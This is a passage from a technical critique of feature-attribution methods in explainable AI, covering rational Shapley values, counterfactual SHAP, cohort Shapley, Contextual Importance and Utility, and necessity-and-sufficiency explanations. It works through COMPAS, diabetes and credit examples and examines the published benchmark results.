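Watson illustrates the method with one case each of auditing, discovery and recourse. He supplied the utilities and chose the comparison groups, and no users took part, so the cases show what the method calculates, but not whether it helps anyone make better decisions. In the closest test with users, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from a variant that also selects comparison cases by the model's output.

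Watson's auditing example uses COMPAS, a commercial program whose risk scores help judges in several US states decide whether to release defendants on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that it was biased against African Americans, though some later analyses have disagreed. The makers of COMPAS have not published its training data or code, so Watson trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to imitate its scores for violent risk. He used ProPublica's data on 5,278 African American and Caucasian defendants in Broward County, Florida. The inputs were age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex.

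The imitation explains about 54% of the variance in the scores, and Watson warns that his conclusions concern the imitation rather than COMPAS itself. This matters particularly for race, because he thinks COMPAS uses information missing from the data. If some of that information is correlated with race, the imitation may have learned to use race in its place.

He explained the scores of 264 high-risk defendants, those at or above the 95th percentile. About 94% of them were African American, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. His comparison group was 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offence and scored in the lower half for predicted risk. Of these, 48% were African American.

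In Watson's analysis, race generally raised the scores of African American defendants and lowered those of white defendants, with both comparison groups and all three reference distributions. With the marginal reference, this racial gap was significantly wider when he used the 356 cases instead of the whole dataset (*t* = 3.874, *p* < 0.001). He considers the wider gap stronger evidence of bias.

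Average attributions for race also rose slightly, but this could happen even if the model treated race the same way in every case. Suppose the model added a fixed amount *w* to the score of every African American defendant. With the marginal reference, an African American defendant's attribution for race would equal *w* times the share of white people in the comparison group, which is 0.40*w* against the whole dataset and 0.52*w* against the 356. A white defendant's attribution would change from −0.60*w* to −0.48*w*. The average for a group that is 94% African American would rise by about a third.

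The gap would stay at *w* in this example, so the racial mix of the comparison group can't explain why Watson found a wider one. The wider gap suggests an interaction, in which race has more effect on the imitation's output when other features take values typical of the 356 cases. The comparison with the whole dataset had already shown that the imitation uses race, since the marginal reference gives zero to an unused feature, but an auditor might well want to know where race has the most effect, and the narrower comparison adds information about that.

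### Bert and Ernie

The diabetes case uses the 442 patients on whom Sundararajan and Najmi had tested the conditional reference. Watson trained a linear model with penalties on large coefficients to predict how far each patient's disease would progress in a year. He focused on the 10% of patients with the worst predicted progression, 265 or higher. Patients can't change their age or sex, so he compared this group with men in the oldest quarter of the dataset. This moved the attributions for age and sex towards zero, while body mass index and blood pressure received large attributions.

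He then imagines two high-risk patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical records. Bert can't imagine giving up bread, pasta and potatoes, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. Each is choosing between a low-fat and a low-carbohydrate diet. Watson assumes that the low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and that the low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure.

| | Bert | Ernie |
|---|---|---|
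| Utility of low-fat diet if the prediction falls below 265 | 5 | 1 |
| Utility of low-fat diet if it does not | −1 | −6 |
| Utility of low-carbohydrate diet if the prediction falls below 265 | 1 | 5 |
| Utility of low-carbohydrate diet if it does not | −6 | −1 |
| Attribution to BMI | 94.9 | 42.6 |
| Attribution to blood pressure | 29.2 | 66.9 |

BMI has the largest attribution for Bert, and blood pressure has the largest for Ernie. Watson interprets these as two ways to lower risk, each suited to one man's tastes. Ordinary Shapley values would give both men the same attributions, with most weight on BMI, and so would favour the low-fat diet for both.

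The two men have the same record, model and rule for filling in unknown features, so their attributions differ only because Watson compared them with different groups of patients, which he does not describe. The ten attributions sum to 146.1 for Bert and 129.0 for Ernie, so by completeness the predictions for Bert's comparison patients must be about 17 points lower on average than those for Ernie's. In a linear model, the same reduction in BMI lowers both men's predictions by the same amount. Bert's larger BMI attribution therefore does not mean that losing weight would help him more than it would help Ernie.

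The utilities also make the explanations irrelevant to the choice of diet. In Watson's formula for expected utility, the probability of each outcome does not depend on the action, and the low-fat diet is better for Bert whether his prediction falls (5 against 1) or not (−1 against −6). He should therefore choose it whatever an explanation leads him to believe. For the same reason, Ernie should choose the low-carbohydrate diet.

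A more realistic calculation would let the chance of success depend on the diet. If the low-fat diet works with probability *q* and the low-carbohydrate diet with probability *r*, their expected utilities for Bert are 6*q* − 1 and 7*r* − 6. If the low-fat diet had at least a one-in-three chance of working, he would never prefer the low-carbohydrate diet. Below that, his choice could depend on both probabilities, which neither list of attributions includes.

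### Ruth's loan

Watson's recourse example used 1,000 German credit records and kept seven features: age, sex, marital status, job, savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. He trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes, to predict the chance of approval. Its average prediction was 0.70. Approving a bad loan costs a bank more than refusing a good one, so he set the approval threshold at 0.74.

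The predictions for 189 refused applicants lay between the average, 0.70, and the threshold. By completeness, their standard attributions must sum to between 0 and 0.04. These attributions explain why the applicants did as well as the average or slightly better, but the applicants presumably want to know why the bank refused them. Comparing them with successful applicants addresses that question. Watson compared them with the top quarter, whose predictions were at least 0.76. The resulting attributions looked fairly similar to the standard ones, except that they had to sum to a negative number.

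This is the clearest advantage over standard SHAP in the three cases. But it comes entirely from the choice of $Y_1$ and requires no utilities or beliefs. Merrick and Taly obtained the same kind of advantage when they compared a rejected borrower with accepted ones.

Watson then describes Ruth, an imaginary 26-year-old who wants to buy a home. The model gives her a 0.73 chance of approval. She could save more, borrow less or repay the loan sooner. She would rather change the terms of the loan than save more, because saving takes longer and the house may be sold in the meantime. She rates borrowing less and repaying sooner at 2 each if the bank approves the loan and −1 each if it does not. She rates saving more at 1 if the bank approves the loan and −2 if it does not.

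The comparison group consists of successful applicants who share Ruth's demographic characteristics. Watson measures the attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal.

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| age | −0.168 |
| duration of the loan | −0.115 |
| savings | +0.013 |
| amount of the loan | +0.061 |
| job | +0.128 |
| sex and marital status | 0 |

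Ruth asks for a loan about twice as long as the comparison group's average, and Watson concludes that a shorter one could get her approved. The amount she requests is also above the group's average, but its attribution is positive, which he notes one might not expect from looking at the successful cases directly.

Raising Ruth's prediction from 0.73 to 0.74 takes only about 0.05 in log-odds. If a shorter loan removed the whole −0.115, her prediction would rise to about 0.75, above the threshold. But the attribution averages the effect of duration over many mixtures of her values with other people's, so it may not match the effect of shortening her loan. Watson does not report running the model on Ruth's application with a shorter loan, which would have shown whether that put her above the threshold.

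Comparing a refused applicant with approved ones does not remove the problem behind the impossibility theorem. In the earlier example, a bank scores applicants by income alone, and an applicant who earns 30 scores 40 under both model A and model B. If the bank approves only scores of 60 or more, the approved applicants are those who earn 50. Comparing the refused applicant with them gives income an attribution of −20 under both models, even though earning 5 more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B.

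The largest negative attribution in Ruth's list goes to her age, which she can't change, even though the comparison was supposed to involve people with similar demographic characteristics. Watson's formula also can't favour a shorter loan over a smaller one, because the two actions have the same payoffs and therefore the same expected utility, whatever Ruth believes. The preference for a shorter loan comes from his informal reading of the attributions.

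### Welcome beliefs and true ones

Watson also gives explicit utilities for the COMPAS case, and they expose a problem with the reward. A 21-year-old Black defendant with a single prior offence is in the highest risk group and is deciding whether to sue the makers of the model. Suing has a utility of 5 if the model is biased and −1 if it is not, while not suing has a utility of 0 either way.

The defendant starts with a belief in bias of 0.5, so the expected utility of suing is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. Watson argues that the wider racial gap makes bias more credible and so raises the reward, but he doesn't say by how much. If the defendant's belief rises to 0.8, the expected utility rises to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The defendant would sue in either case. The reward depends on the defendant's belief, so it rises by the same amount whether or not the model is biased. If the model is unbiased,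 the defendant loses 1 by suing with either explanation.

The rule can even select the explanation that leads to the worse decision. Suppose the model is unbiased, and one comparison correctly lowers the defendant's belief in bias to 0.1. The expected utility of suing is then −0.4, so the defendant doesn't sue, and the reward is 0. Another comparison leaves the belief at 0.5, so the defendant sues and the reward is 2. The algorithm returns the attributions from the second comparison, although the defendant would have been better off with the first.

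The same thing can happen at the bank. An applicant with low income and low savings scores 20. Income receives an attribution of −19 when the applicant is compared with all past applicants, and −40 when compared with only the approved ones. If the larger number makes the applicant more confident that a high income would secure the loan, the comparison with approved applicants earns the higher reward. But a high income alone would raise the score only to 50, and the bank would refuse again.

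A rational person who looks at several lists should base their beliefs on all of them, and one who knows that a program selected a list for its high reward should allow for that selection. A defender of the method could therefore reply that such a person would not be fooled, but this reply removes the purpose of the search. After taking every list into account, the person has one set of beliefs and one best action, so they have no reason to keep only the list with the highest reward. The algorithm instead computes a separate belief from each list.

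### The ordinary value of information

Decision theorists usually value evidence before they know its content, averaging over everything it might show. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this standard to explanations. With *V* for the evidence and *s* for the true state of the world, the value is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_{a}\mathrm{E}[u(a,s)\mid V]\Bigr]-\max_{a}\mathrm{E}[u(a,s)].$$

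The expression subtracts what a person could expect from the best action without the evidence from what they could expect on average with it.

Suppose the defendant receives an explanation that indicates either bias or no bias and is equally reliable in both cases. Without any explanation, the defendant assigns bias a probability of 0.5 and can expect a utility of 2.

| Reliability | Expected utility if it indicates bias | Expected utility if it indicates no bias | Average | Value of the explanation |
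|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8 (sue) | 0.2 (sue) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.4 (sue) | 0 (don't sue) | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 5 (sue) | 0 (don't sue) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation with 80% reliability has no value, because the defendant would sue whatever it indicated. Watson's reward would still rise from 2 to 3.8 if it indicated bias. The average also includes the equally likely case in which belief in bias falls to 0.2. More reliable evidence is valuable because it can stop the defendant from bringing a case that would fail, but the reward does not include this benefit.

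Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who already has the features and the prediction, because the explanation is a function of those two and cannot contain more information. Their ideal decision maker knows how the features relate to the true state. A defendant who does not know how the risk model works may learn something about it from its attributions. But by the same reasoning, an ideal reasoner who had the model and all 356 comparison cases would gain nothing from Watson's summary of them. The summary must help because people have difficulty processing so much information, and his theorem about perfectly rational agents does not address this.

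The value of information, unlike a reward based on belief alone, can be estimated from cases with known outcomes. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate it for the decision whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the disease was present and 0 if it was absent, and doing nothing scored 0.5. Ideal use of the patients' features would have raised the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. On their own, SHAP and LIME attributions carried less useful information for this decision than examples of similar patients, which in turn carried much less than the features. A comparable test of rational Shapley values would need decisions with known right answers and would have to count the cases in which the attributions led to a wrong decision.

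### Confirmation bias

Watson anticipates the objection that people could search through comparison groups until they find attributions that support what they want to believe. His account of Ruth shows how this might happen. He writes that if she finds a shorter loan too burdensome, she can try another group of successful applicants who took longer loans. Her loan's duration would then look less unusual and would probably receive a smaller negative attribution, although the model and her application would be unchanged.

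He replies that a search can fail. If no approved applicant meets the user's conditions, the subspace is empty and the user learns that the request was impossible, as happened to the applicant who asked about approved low earners. But an empty group rules out only one comparison, and the user can try the others. The defendant's preferred explanation came from a group of 356 real people.

Watson also expects groups with only a few cases to give unstable estimates, and he argues that a good statistical test would stop users from relying on them. He says little about such tests but believes they would be easy to add. Large groups can also mislead, though, and searching through many groups raises the chance that one will pass a test by luck. A valid test would have to account for every group the user tried.

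Finally, Watson observes that people will disagree about the right comparison. A loan applicant and a bank manager may differ, for instance, over whether an applicant can change a credit score. Watson therefore wants everyone to state their choices of $D_S$, $D_R$ and $Y_1$ openly, as Bayesian statisticians do with their initial beliefs, so that others can criticise them. This would make it harder for a bank to present a flattering comparison as the only one. But Bayesians declare their initial beliefs before they see the data, while his algorithm selects the comparison after computing the rewards, so a user could honestly report the final group without mentioning the others.

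Fixing the group in advance would prevent this kind of selection, but it would also remove the search for the highest reward. The method would then differ little from Merrick and Taly's earlier proposal to choose a comparison that suits the question.

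## Other context-sensitive methods and their benchmark tests

Other methods also adapt an attribution to its context, but they follow a rule that the analyst fixes before seeing any results. Context means something different in each. In counterfactual SHAP, it is the outcome the person wanted, so the person is compared with similar people who got that outcome. In cohort Shapley, it is a group of people who resemble the person on the known features. In Contextual Importance and Utility, it is the rest of the person's own record, which stays fixed while one feature changes. A fourth approach, based on necessity and sufficiency, lets the user choose any distribution of cases as the context.

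### Counterfactual SHAP

Merrick and Taly compared a rejected borrower with accepted applicants in general. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) object that many accepted applicants may have little in common with the rejected borrower. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for years. Counterfactual SHAP therefore finds a set of counterfactuals for each person, uses them as the background data and computes Shapley values with the marginal reference as usual. This automates the search for comparison cases, which rational Shapley values leave to the user.

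The analyst must supply a program that returns several counterfactuals. In their tests, Albini and colleagues used the 100 nearest training cases that had received the other decision. To measure distance, they converted each value to its percentile in the training data and added up the differences.

In the credit example, the bank approves only applicants with high income and high savings, so the method gives the refused applicant −50 for income and 0 for savings, as would any comparison with approved applicants. If the bank lowers the approval mark to 50, it also approves the ten applicants with high income and low savings. Compared with all 50 approved applicants, the refused applicant then gets −48 for income and +6 for savings. The 40 with high income and high savings are the nearest, because they differ from this applicant only in income. Comparing the applicant with those 40 alone still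 gives −50 and 0.

By completeness, the attributions sum to the applicant's score minus the average score of the counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals lie close to the approval threshold, this sum is close to the applicant's shortfall in points. Standard attributions don't reflect that shortfall. Albini and colleagues also tried moving each counterfactual in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the decision boundary. This brought the average score close to the threshold and hardly changed the test results.

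A Shapley value doesn't tell anyone which way to change a feature, so the method adds a trend for each one:

$$\tau_i=\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[x'_i]-x_i\bigr).$$

Here $x'_i$ is the feature's value in a counterfactual and $x_i$ is the person's own value. The refused applicant's trend is upward for income and zero for savings. Because the trend is an average, it can point the wrong way. If half the counterfactuals have a value of 40 and half have 70, the trend for a person at 50 is upward, although going down to 40 is a smaller change than going up to 70.

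The trend also doesn't show how the score changes between a person's current input and the counterfactuals. In model B from the proof of the impossibility theorem, people who earn 50 score 60 and get the loan, so the trend for someone who earns 30 is upward. But earning 5 more would lower that person's score.

### A test with simulated applicants

Albini and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SHAP by simulating people who act on an explanation. Each simulated person changes only the *k* features that counted most against them, moving each one in the direction of its trend. The person splits the change between these features either in proportion to their attributions or at random, and continues in a straight line until the decision changes. The explanation's "counterfactual-ability" is the negative of the total distance moved, measured in percentiles. For example, moving income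 from the 30th to the 50th percentile and savings from the 60th to the 65th gives −0.25. If the line never reaches a better decision, the score is minus infinity.

Albini and colleagues trained tree models on data about home equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and wine quality, and explained up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions for each dataset. The strongest competing method was SHAP with background data drawn from all cases that had received the other decision. The table gives the percentage of cases in which counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change than this method, minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one.

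| Features changed | Home equity credit | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Albini and colleagues' method loses on both credit datasets when the person changes only one feature, although they conclude that it wins on all three datasets. It would therefore not have helped someone who acts on the main reason alone. The results also depend on the number of neighbours. With a single neighbour, the figure for home equity credit and five features falls to −31.7, and with 1,000 neighbours the figure for wine falls to −37.0.

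The score partly favours Counterfactual SHAP by design, because the method selects its background data by percentile distance and the score measures the same distance. The competitors also used worse trends. Ordinary SHAP has none, so Albini and colleagues gave it one trend per feature for everybody, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome across the training set. If some wines are too acidic and others are not acidic enough, a single trend points in the wrong direction for one of the two groups. Some of the advantage in the table may therefore come from the personal trends rather than the attributions. Giving every method the same trends would separate the two effects.

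No attribution can score better than moving straight to the easiest counterfactual to reach, which is the best option for a person who can make any change. Albini and colleagues prefer attributions because a single counterfactual leaves people no choice and a large set is hard to take in. Their experiments can't test that advantage because the people are simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that real users may behave quite differently.

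### When Shapley values and counterfactuals agree

An analyst can also turn counterfactuals into an attribution by counting how often each feature changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves when such a count matches the Shapley values, after altering both methods. The value function uses the model's decision, 0 or 1, instead of its score. In the count, each counterfactual contributes one point, split equally among the features it changes.

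In their example, the decision is 1 if feature 1 is present with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. All six features of the case equal 1, and a counterfactual sets the first five to 0.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the count | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

Feature 5 has no effect on the decision, but the count gives it as much credit as feature 1, which can reverse the decision on its own.

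The two methods agree if every counterfactual is "maximally sparse", meaning that restoring the original value of any changed feature, alone or with others, also restores the original decision. In every order, the first changed feature to be restored then brings back the decision and gets all the credit. Each of the *c* changed features comes first equally often, so each gets 1/*c*, which is also its share of the count.

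The counterfactual in the example fails this condition, because restoring feature 5 makes no difference. The sparse alternatives change the features in {1}, {2, 3} or {2, 4}. Albini and colleagues list {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, but those are the smallest sets that preserve the original decision, so they don't fit the paper's definition. The slip does not affect the theorem.

Using the decision in place of the score discards some detail. For example, an applicant with low income and low savings scores 20, and the ordinary attributions, compared with approved applicants, are −40 for income and −30 for savings. Raising only one of them still leads to refusal, so the counterfactual that raises both is maximally sparse, and each feature gets an attribution of one half even though income lowers the score more.

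Counterfactuals taken from the data usually include unnecessary changes, because a nearest neighbour is a different person. Albini and colleagues measured how feature rankings shifted when they removed these changes to make the counterfactuals sparse, using 1,000 predictions for each of three datasets. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley methods and from 0.03 to 0.77 for the counts. They warn against using such counts to find out which features a model relies on unless the counterfactuals are sparse. Sparse counterfactuals can be less realistic, however, because a change that has no effect on the decision may still be needed to make the case plausible.

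### Cohort Shapley

Counterfactual SHAP compares a person with real people, but still mixes their values with the person's own. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) avoid such mixtures in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*. They note that mixing hospital records could produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, or whose average oxygen level is below the minimum.

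For each feature, the user decides which people count as similar to the person whose prediction needs explaining. The cohort $C_S$ consists of everyone who is similar on all the features in *S*, whatever their other values. The value function is the cohort's average prediction:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S} f(x_i).$$

Suppose only people with exactly the same value count as similar. For the refused applicant, the cohort for low income is then the 50 low earners, and the cohort for high savings is the 50 people with high savings. Their average scores, 24 and 80, match the conditional reference's values, so the attributions are again −34.5 for income and +21.5 for savings. With exact matching, cohort Shapley always equals the conditional reference applied to the observed data.

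The calculation uses only predictions that the model has already made, so an auditor with a list of past applicants and their scores could do it without access to the model.

Exact matching on features such as age would often leave a cohort of one, so the user must choose how close two values must be to count as similar. This choice can change the sum of the attributions as well as how it is divided among the features. If the user treats high and low savings as similar, knowing the applicant's savings never narrows the cohort. Income then gets −29 and savings get 0. The sum changes from −13 to −29 because the attributions now explain the average score of all low earners, 24, instead of the applicant's own score, 40.

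Mase and colleagues tested cohort Shapley on a model of house prices in 506 Boston districts. For one district, they compared it with Shapley values that use a single baseline, the average of all districts. The crime rate received the largest attribution from the baseline method and one of the smallest from cohort Shapley. They trace this to an input that mixed the district's values with the averages, so that both the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots were high. The model predicted a price of 14.17 for this mixture, compared with 28.38 for the district itself, but there was no reason to trust the lower prediction because no district in the training data was close to that combination.

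This clearly shows the trouble impossible inputs can cause. Mase and colleagues picked the district because some of its mixtures would be far from real data, although they say many other districts share this property. The average district is also an unusually artificial baseline, because it averages features that can only be whole numbers.

The opposite problem arises in the same district with the zoning variable, which the model hardly uses. The baseline method gave it zero, but cohort Shapley gave it one of the largest attributions, because districts with large lots also tend to have fewer poor residents, and the model does use that variable. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage for detecting redlining, where a lender disadvantages certain neighbourhoods or groups through related features. The method can even produce an attribution for a protected characteristic that was never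 in the model's training data. They add that a large value does not prove redlining and should be investigated further.

### Contextual Importance and Utility

Kary Främling has developed Contextual Importance and Utility since the 1990s, long before SHAP. The method borrows the ideas of importance and utility from decision theory. In a student's average grade, for example, a course's importance is its number of credits, and its utility is how good the student's grade in it was. Neither requires a comparison with other students. A Shapley value combines importance and utility in a single number, measured relative to an average.

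Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, extends importance and utility to any model. He defines the context as the input values of the case itself. The analyst varies feature *i* over its possible values, keeps the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest outputs, $y^{\min}_i$ and $y^{\max}_i$. With *y* for the actual output and $[m, M]$ for the full range of outputs, which the analyst also supplies,

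$$\mathrm{CI}_i=\frac{y^{\max}_i-y^{\min}_i}{M-m},\qquad \mathrm{CU}_i=\frac{y-y^{\min}_i}{y^{\max}_i-y^{\min}_i}.$$

Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the output range that the feature can cover in this context. Contextual utility (CU) is 0 if the feature's current value is the worst possible and 1 if it is the best.

The credit model's scores range from 20 to 90. With savings fixed at high, the refused applicant's score is 40 if income is low and 90 if income is high. With income fixed at low, the score is 20 if savings are low and 40 if savings are high.

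| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score | Importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 40 | 90 | 50/70 ≈ 0.71 | 0 |
| savings | 20 | 40 | 20/70 ≈ 0.29 | 1 |

The applicant learns that income matters most and has the worst possible value, while savings matter less and have the best possible value. The applicant can also multiply income's importance by 70 to get the 50 points that a high income would add.

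A third quantity, contextual influence, resembles a Shapley value:

$$\varphi_i=\mathrm{CI}_i\,(\mathrm{CU}_i-r).$$

The reference level *r* is 0.5 by default. This gives income a contextual influence of about −0.36 and savings about +0.14, or −25 and +10 points. These happen to be close to the Shapley values of −24 and +11, but contextual influences need not satisfy completeness. For example, an applicant with high income and high savings gets +25 and +20 points, a total of 45, although a score of 90 is only 35 points above the middle of the range.

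The reference level does not correspond to a single comparison case shared by all features either. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) sets it to the model's average output to match SHAP. At the bank, the average score of 53 lies 47% of the way from 20 to 90, so the reference level is 0.47. Because each feature has its own range of scores, that level means a score of about 64 for income and about 29 for savings.

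### Fifty repeated runs

In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023), Främling compared contextual influence with LIME and a sampling estimate of Shapley values, running each method 50 times on four cases. Two cases came from known formulas, one was an eight-year-old passenger on the Titanic, and one was a person in census data on income. Contextual influence hardly varied between runs, while LIME and the Shapley estimates varied considerably.

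The simplest formula was $0.4x_1+0.3x_2+0.2x_3+0.1x_4$, with every input at its average of 0.5. The true Shapley values are all zero, but the estimates changed sign from run to run. The importance values were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in every run. Främling also averaged over 1,000 cases to estimate each feature's overall importance. Fifty repetitions took 713 seconds with his method and 27,786 seconds with the Shapley estimates.

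These results favour Främling's method on speed and stability, but they don't establish that its explanations are more accurate. For the two formulas, he deliberately chose cases whose Shapley values are near zero, where even a tiny sampling error can reverse the sign. Averaged over the 50 runs, the Shapley estimates for the simple formula were within 0.005 of the true values. The lowest and highest outputs of that formula are also easy to find, because they always occur at the ends of each input's range. An exact Shapley calculation for a linear formula would have given the same values in every run.

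### What varying one feature misses

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's objection to hiding one feature at a time also applies to Främling's method, which gives both inputs of "1 OR 1" an importance of zero. A less extreme case occurs in the bank example, where an applicant with low income and low savings scores 20. A high income alone would add 30 points and high savings alone would add 20, so neither would secure the loan. Together they would add 70 and secure it easily, but the separate importance values of 30/70 and 20/70 do not show this.

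Främling's remedy is to vary several features together and give the group a name. In his 2020 test on iris flowers, petal length had an importance of 0.638 for the species virginica and petal width had 0.448. Varied together as "petal size and shape", they had an importance of 0.903. The analyst has to know which features to group, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature. The method adapts to users mainly by letting the analyst match the vocabulary of the groups to the audience. It still gives the same answer to two people with the same record, groups and reference level, even if they want to know different things.

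Importance depends only on the highest and lowest outputs, so it is also unaffected by how common the feature values that produce them are. In the census data, few people have any capital gains, but a large gain sharply raises the predicted probability of a high income. Capital gains accounted for 29.9% of overall importance by Främling's measure, which reflects how much a feature could change a prediction. They accounted for 14.0% by the average size of the Shapley values, which reflects how much a feature typically changes a prediction.

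An important feature may not be one that a person can usefully change, either. The Titanic passenger's most important feature, for example, was his age. In the 2024 paper, Främling acknowledges that people also need to know which changes are possible and what they cost. He also warns that changing one feature can alter the importance of the others. If the refused applicant's income rose, for example, the importance of savings would double from 20/70 to 40/70. Varying one feature can also create unrealistic cases, as the marginal reference does. When the model's output for such cases is unpredictable, Främling leaves the problem to further research.

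### Necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, let the user specify most of what the other methods fix. The user supplies a context, which is a distribution of cases, and a list of candidate conditions, such as "income is low". For a condition *c* and an outcome *y*, they define two probabilities over the cases *z* in the context:

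$$\mathrm{PS}(c,y)=P\bigl(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{PN}(c,y)=P\bigl(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\bigr).$$

Here $c(z)=1$ means the case meets the condition. Sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases meeting the condition that also have the outcome. Necessity (PN) is the share of cases with the outcome that also meet the condition. Both require a yes-or-no outcome, so a user has to convert a score into one, for instance by checking whether it falls below the approval mark.

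Take the bank's 100 past applicants as the context and refusal as the outcome. The bank refused 60 of them.

| Condition | Applicants who meet it | Refused | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50/60 ≈ 0.83 |
| high savings | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 10/60 ≈ 0.17 |
| low income and high savings | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10/60 ≈ 0.17 |

Most users would find the last condition needlessly long, since low income alone is sufficient. The search program, LENS, therefore also takes a threshold for sufficiency and a ranking of the conditions by preference. It goes through the conditions from most to least preferred and keeps each one that reaches the threshold, unless it has already kept one that the user prefers. The conditions it keeps are the minimal sufficient factors, and it then calculates what share of the cases with the outcome they cover together.

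If the threshold is 0.9 and the user prefers any condition to a longer version of it, the program keeps "low income", rejects "high savings" and skips the combination. The result covers 50 of the 60 refusals. The other ten refused applicants had high incomes but low savings.

The program's answer can change with the context. The applicant might ask what would be sufficient for approval. The bank approved 40 of the 50 high earners in its records, so high income alone has a sufficiency of 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the program returns "high income and high savings". If the context includes only people with high savings, like the applicant, the sufficiency of high income rises to 1 and the program returns it alone.

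The ranking uses the user's preferences to select which of the sufficient conditions to show. One of Watson's two credit applicants wants more education, and the other wants more savings. If both changes reach the threshold, the applicant who ranks education first gets only the condition about education, and the other gets only the one about savings. Unlike the reward in rational Shapley values, these preferences cannot raise a condition's measured sufficiency.

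Watson and colleagues also connect sufficiency with Shapley values. For a yes-or-no prediction, the average output when only the features in *S* are known is the probability of a "yes", which is the sufficiency of those features' values. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution to sufficiency. With the marginal reference, the refused applicant's probability of refusal is 0.6 when nothing is known, 1 when the low income is known, 0.5 when the high savings are known and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are 0.45 for income and −0.05 for savings. The applicant could not tell from these values that a low income alone guaranteed refusal, but could tell from the minimal sufficient factor.

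Sufficiency here is a matter of degree, with a threshold set by the user, whereas Létoffé and colleagues treat it as all-or-nothing. With a lower threshold, more conditions count as sufficient, and together they cover more of the cases with the outcome.

Watson and colleagues prove that the program, given exact probabilities, finds every minimal sufficient factor and nothing else. When it estimates the probabilities from a sample, it uses a statistical test to decide whether a condition reaches the threshold, and the user can adjust the test for the number of conditions tried. The search prioritizes completeness over speed, so it suits a moderate number of features.

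Watson and colleagues report that their method performed competitively with existing tools in their own comparisons on various tasks. However, its explanations depend heavily on the user's inputs. An applicant who leaves a condition off the list will never see it in an explanation, and few applicants could specify a distribution of cases without help.

A later proposal, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), searches for features that are both sufficient and necessary and lets the user adjust the balance between the two. Changing the balance revealed important sets of features that a search for only one property would have missed. It also found that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify either sufficient or necessary features. As with the counterexamples based on relevance, this finding counts against an attribution only if the user wanted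 to know which features are sufficient or necessary.

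## Repeated runs and comparisons between methods

Two explanations of an applicant's score may differ because the analyst reran the estimator with a new random sample, retrained the model, or switched to another attribution method. A rerun changes only the estimate. Retraining changes the model, and another method usually calculates a different quantity, so in those two cases both explanations can be correct.

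The refused applicant's attributions, −24 for income and +11 for savings, come from comparisons with all 100 past applicants. Suppose the bank saves time by drawing only ten of them as background data. One draw might contain seven people with low income and low savings, one with low income and high savings, and two with high income and high savings. The attributions would then be −10 for income and +14 for savings, so savings would replace income as the leading feature.

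Larger samples reduce this variation slowly. If the bank draws *K* cases from a large file with the same mix of applicants, the standard error of income's attribution is about 24/√*K* points, or 7.6 points for ten cases and 2.4 for 100. With 100 cases, income would almost always come first, because its attribution is much larger than savings'. In models with more features, the attributions are often much closer together.

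### Five explanations of one prediction

Hwang and colleagues call it "explanation multiplicity" when one method gives substantially different explanations for the same prediction. In their example, a neural network assigns a loan applicant, Alice, a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. They ran KernelSHAP five times on this prediction without changing the model or Alice's record.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
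|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Two of Alice's five runs had no top-three feature in common, but she is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs, compared with none for Alice.

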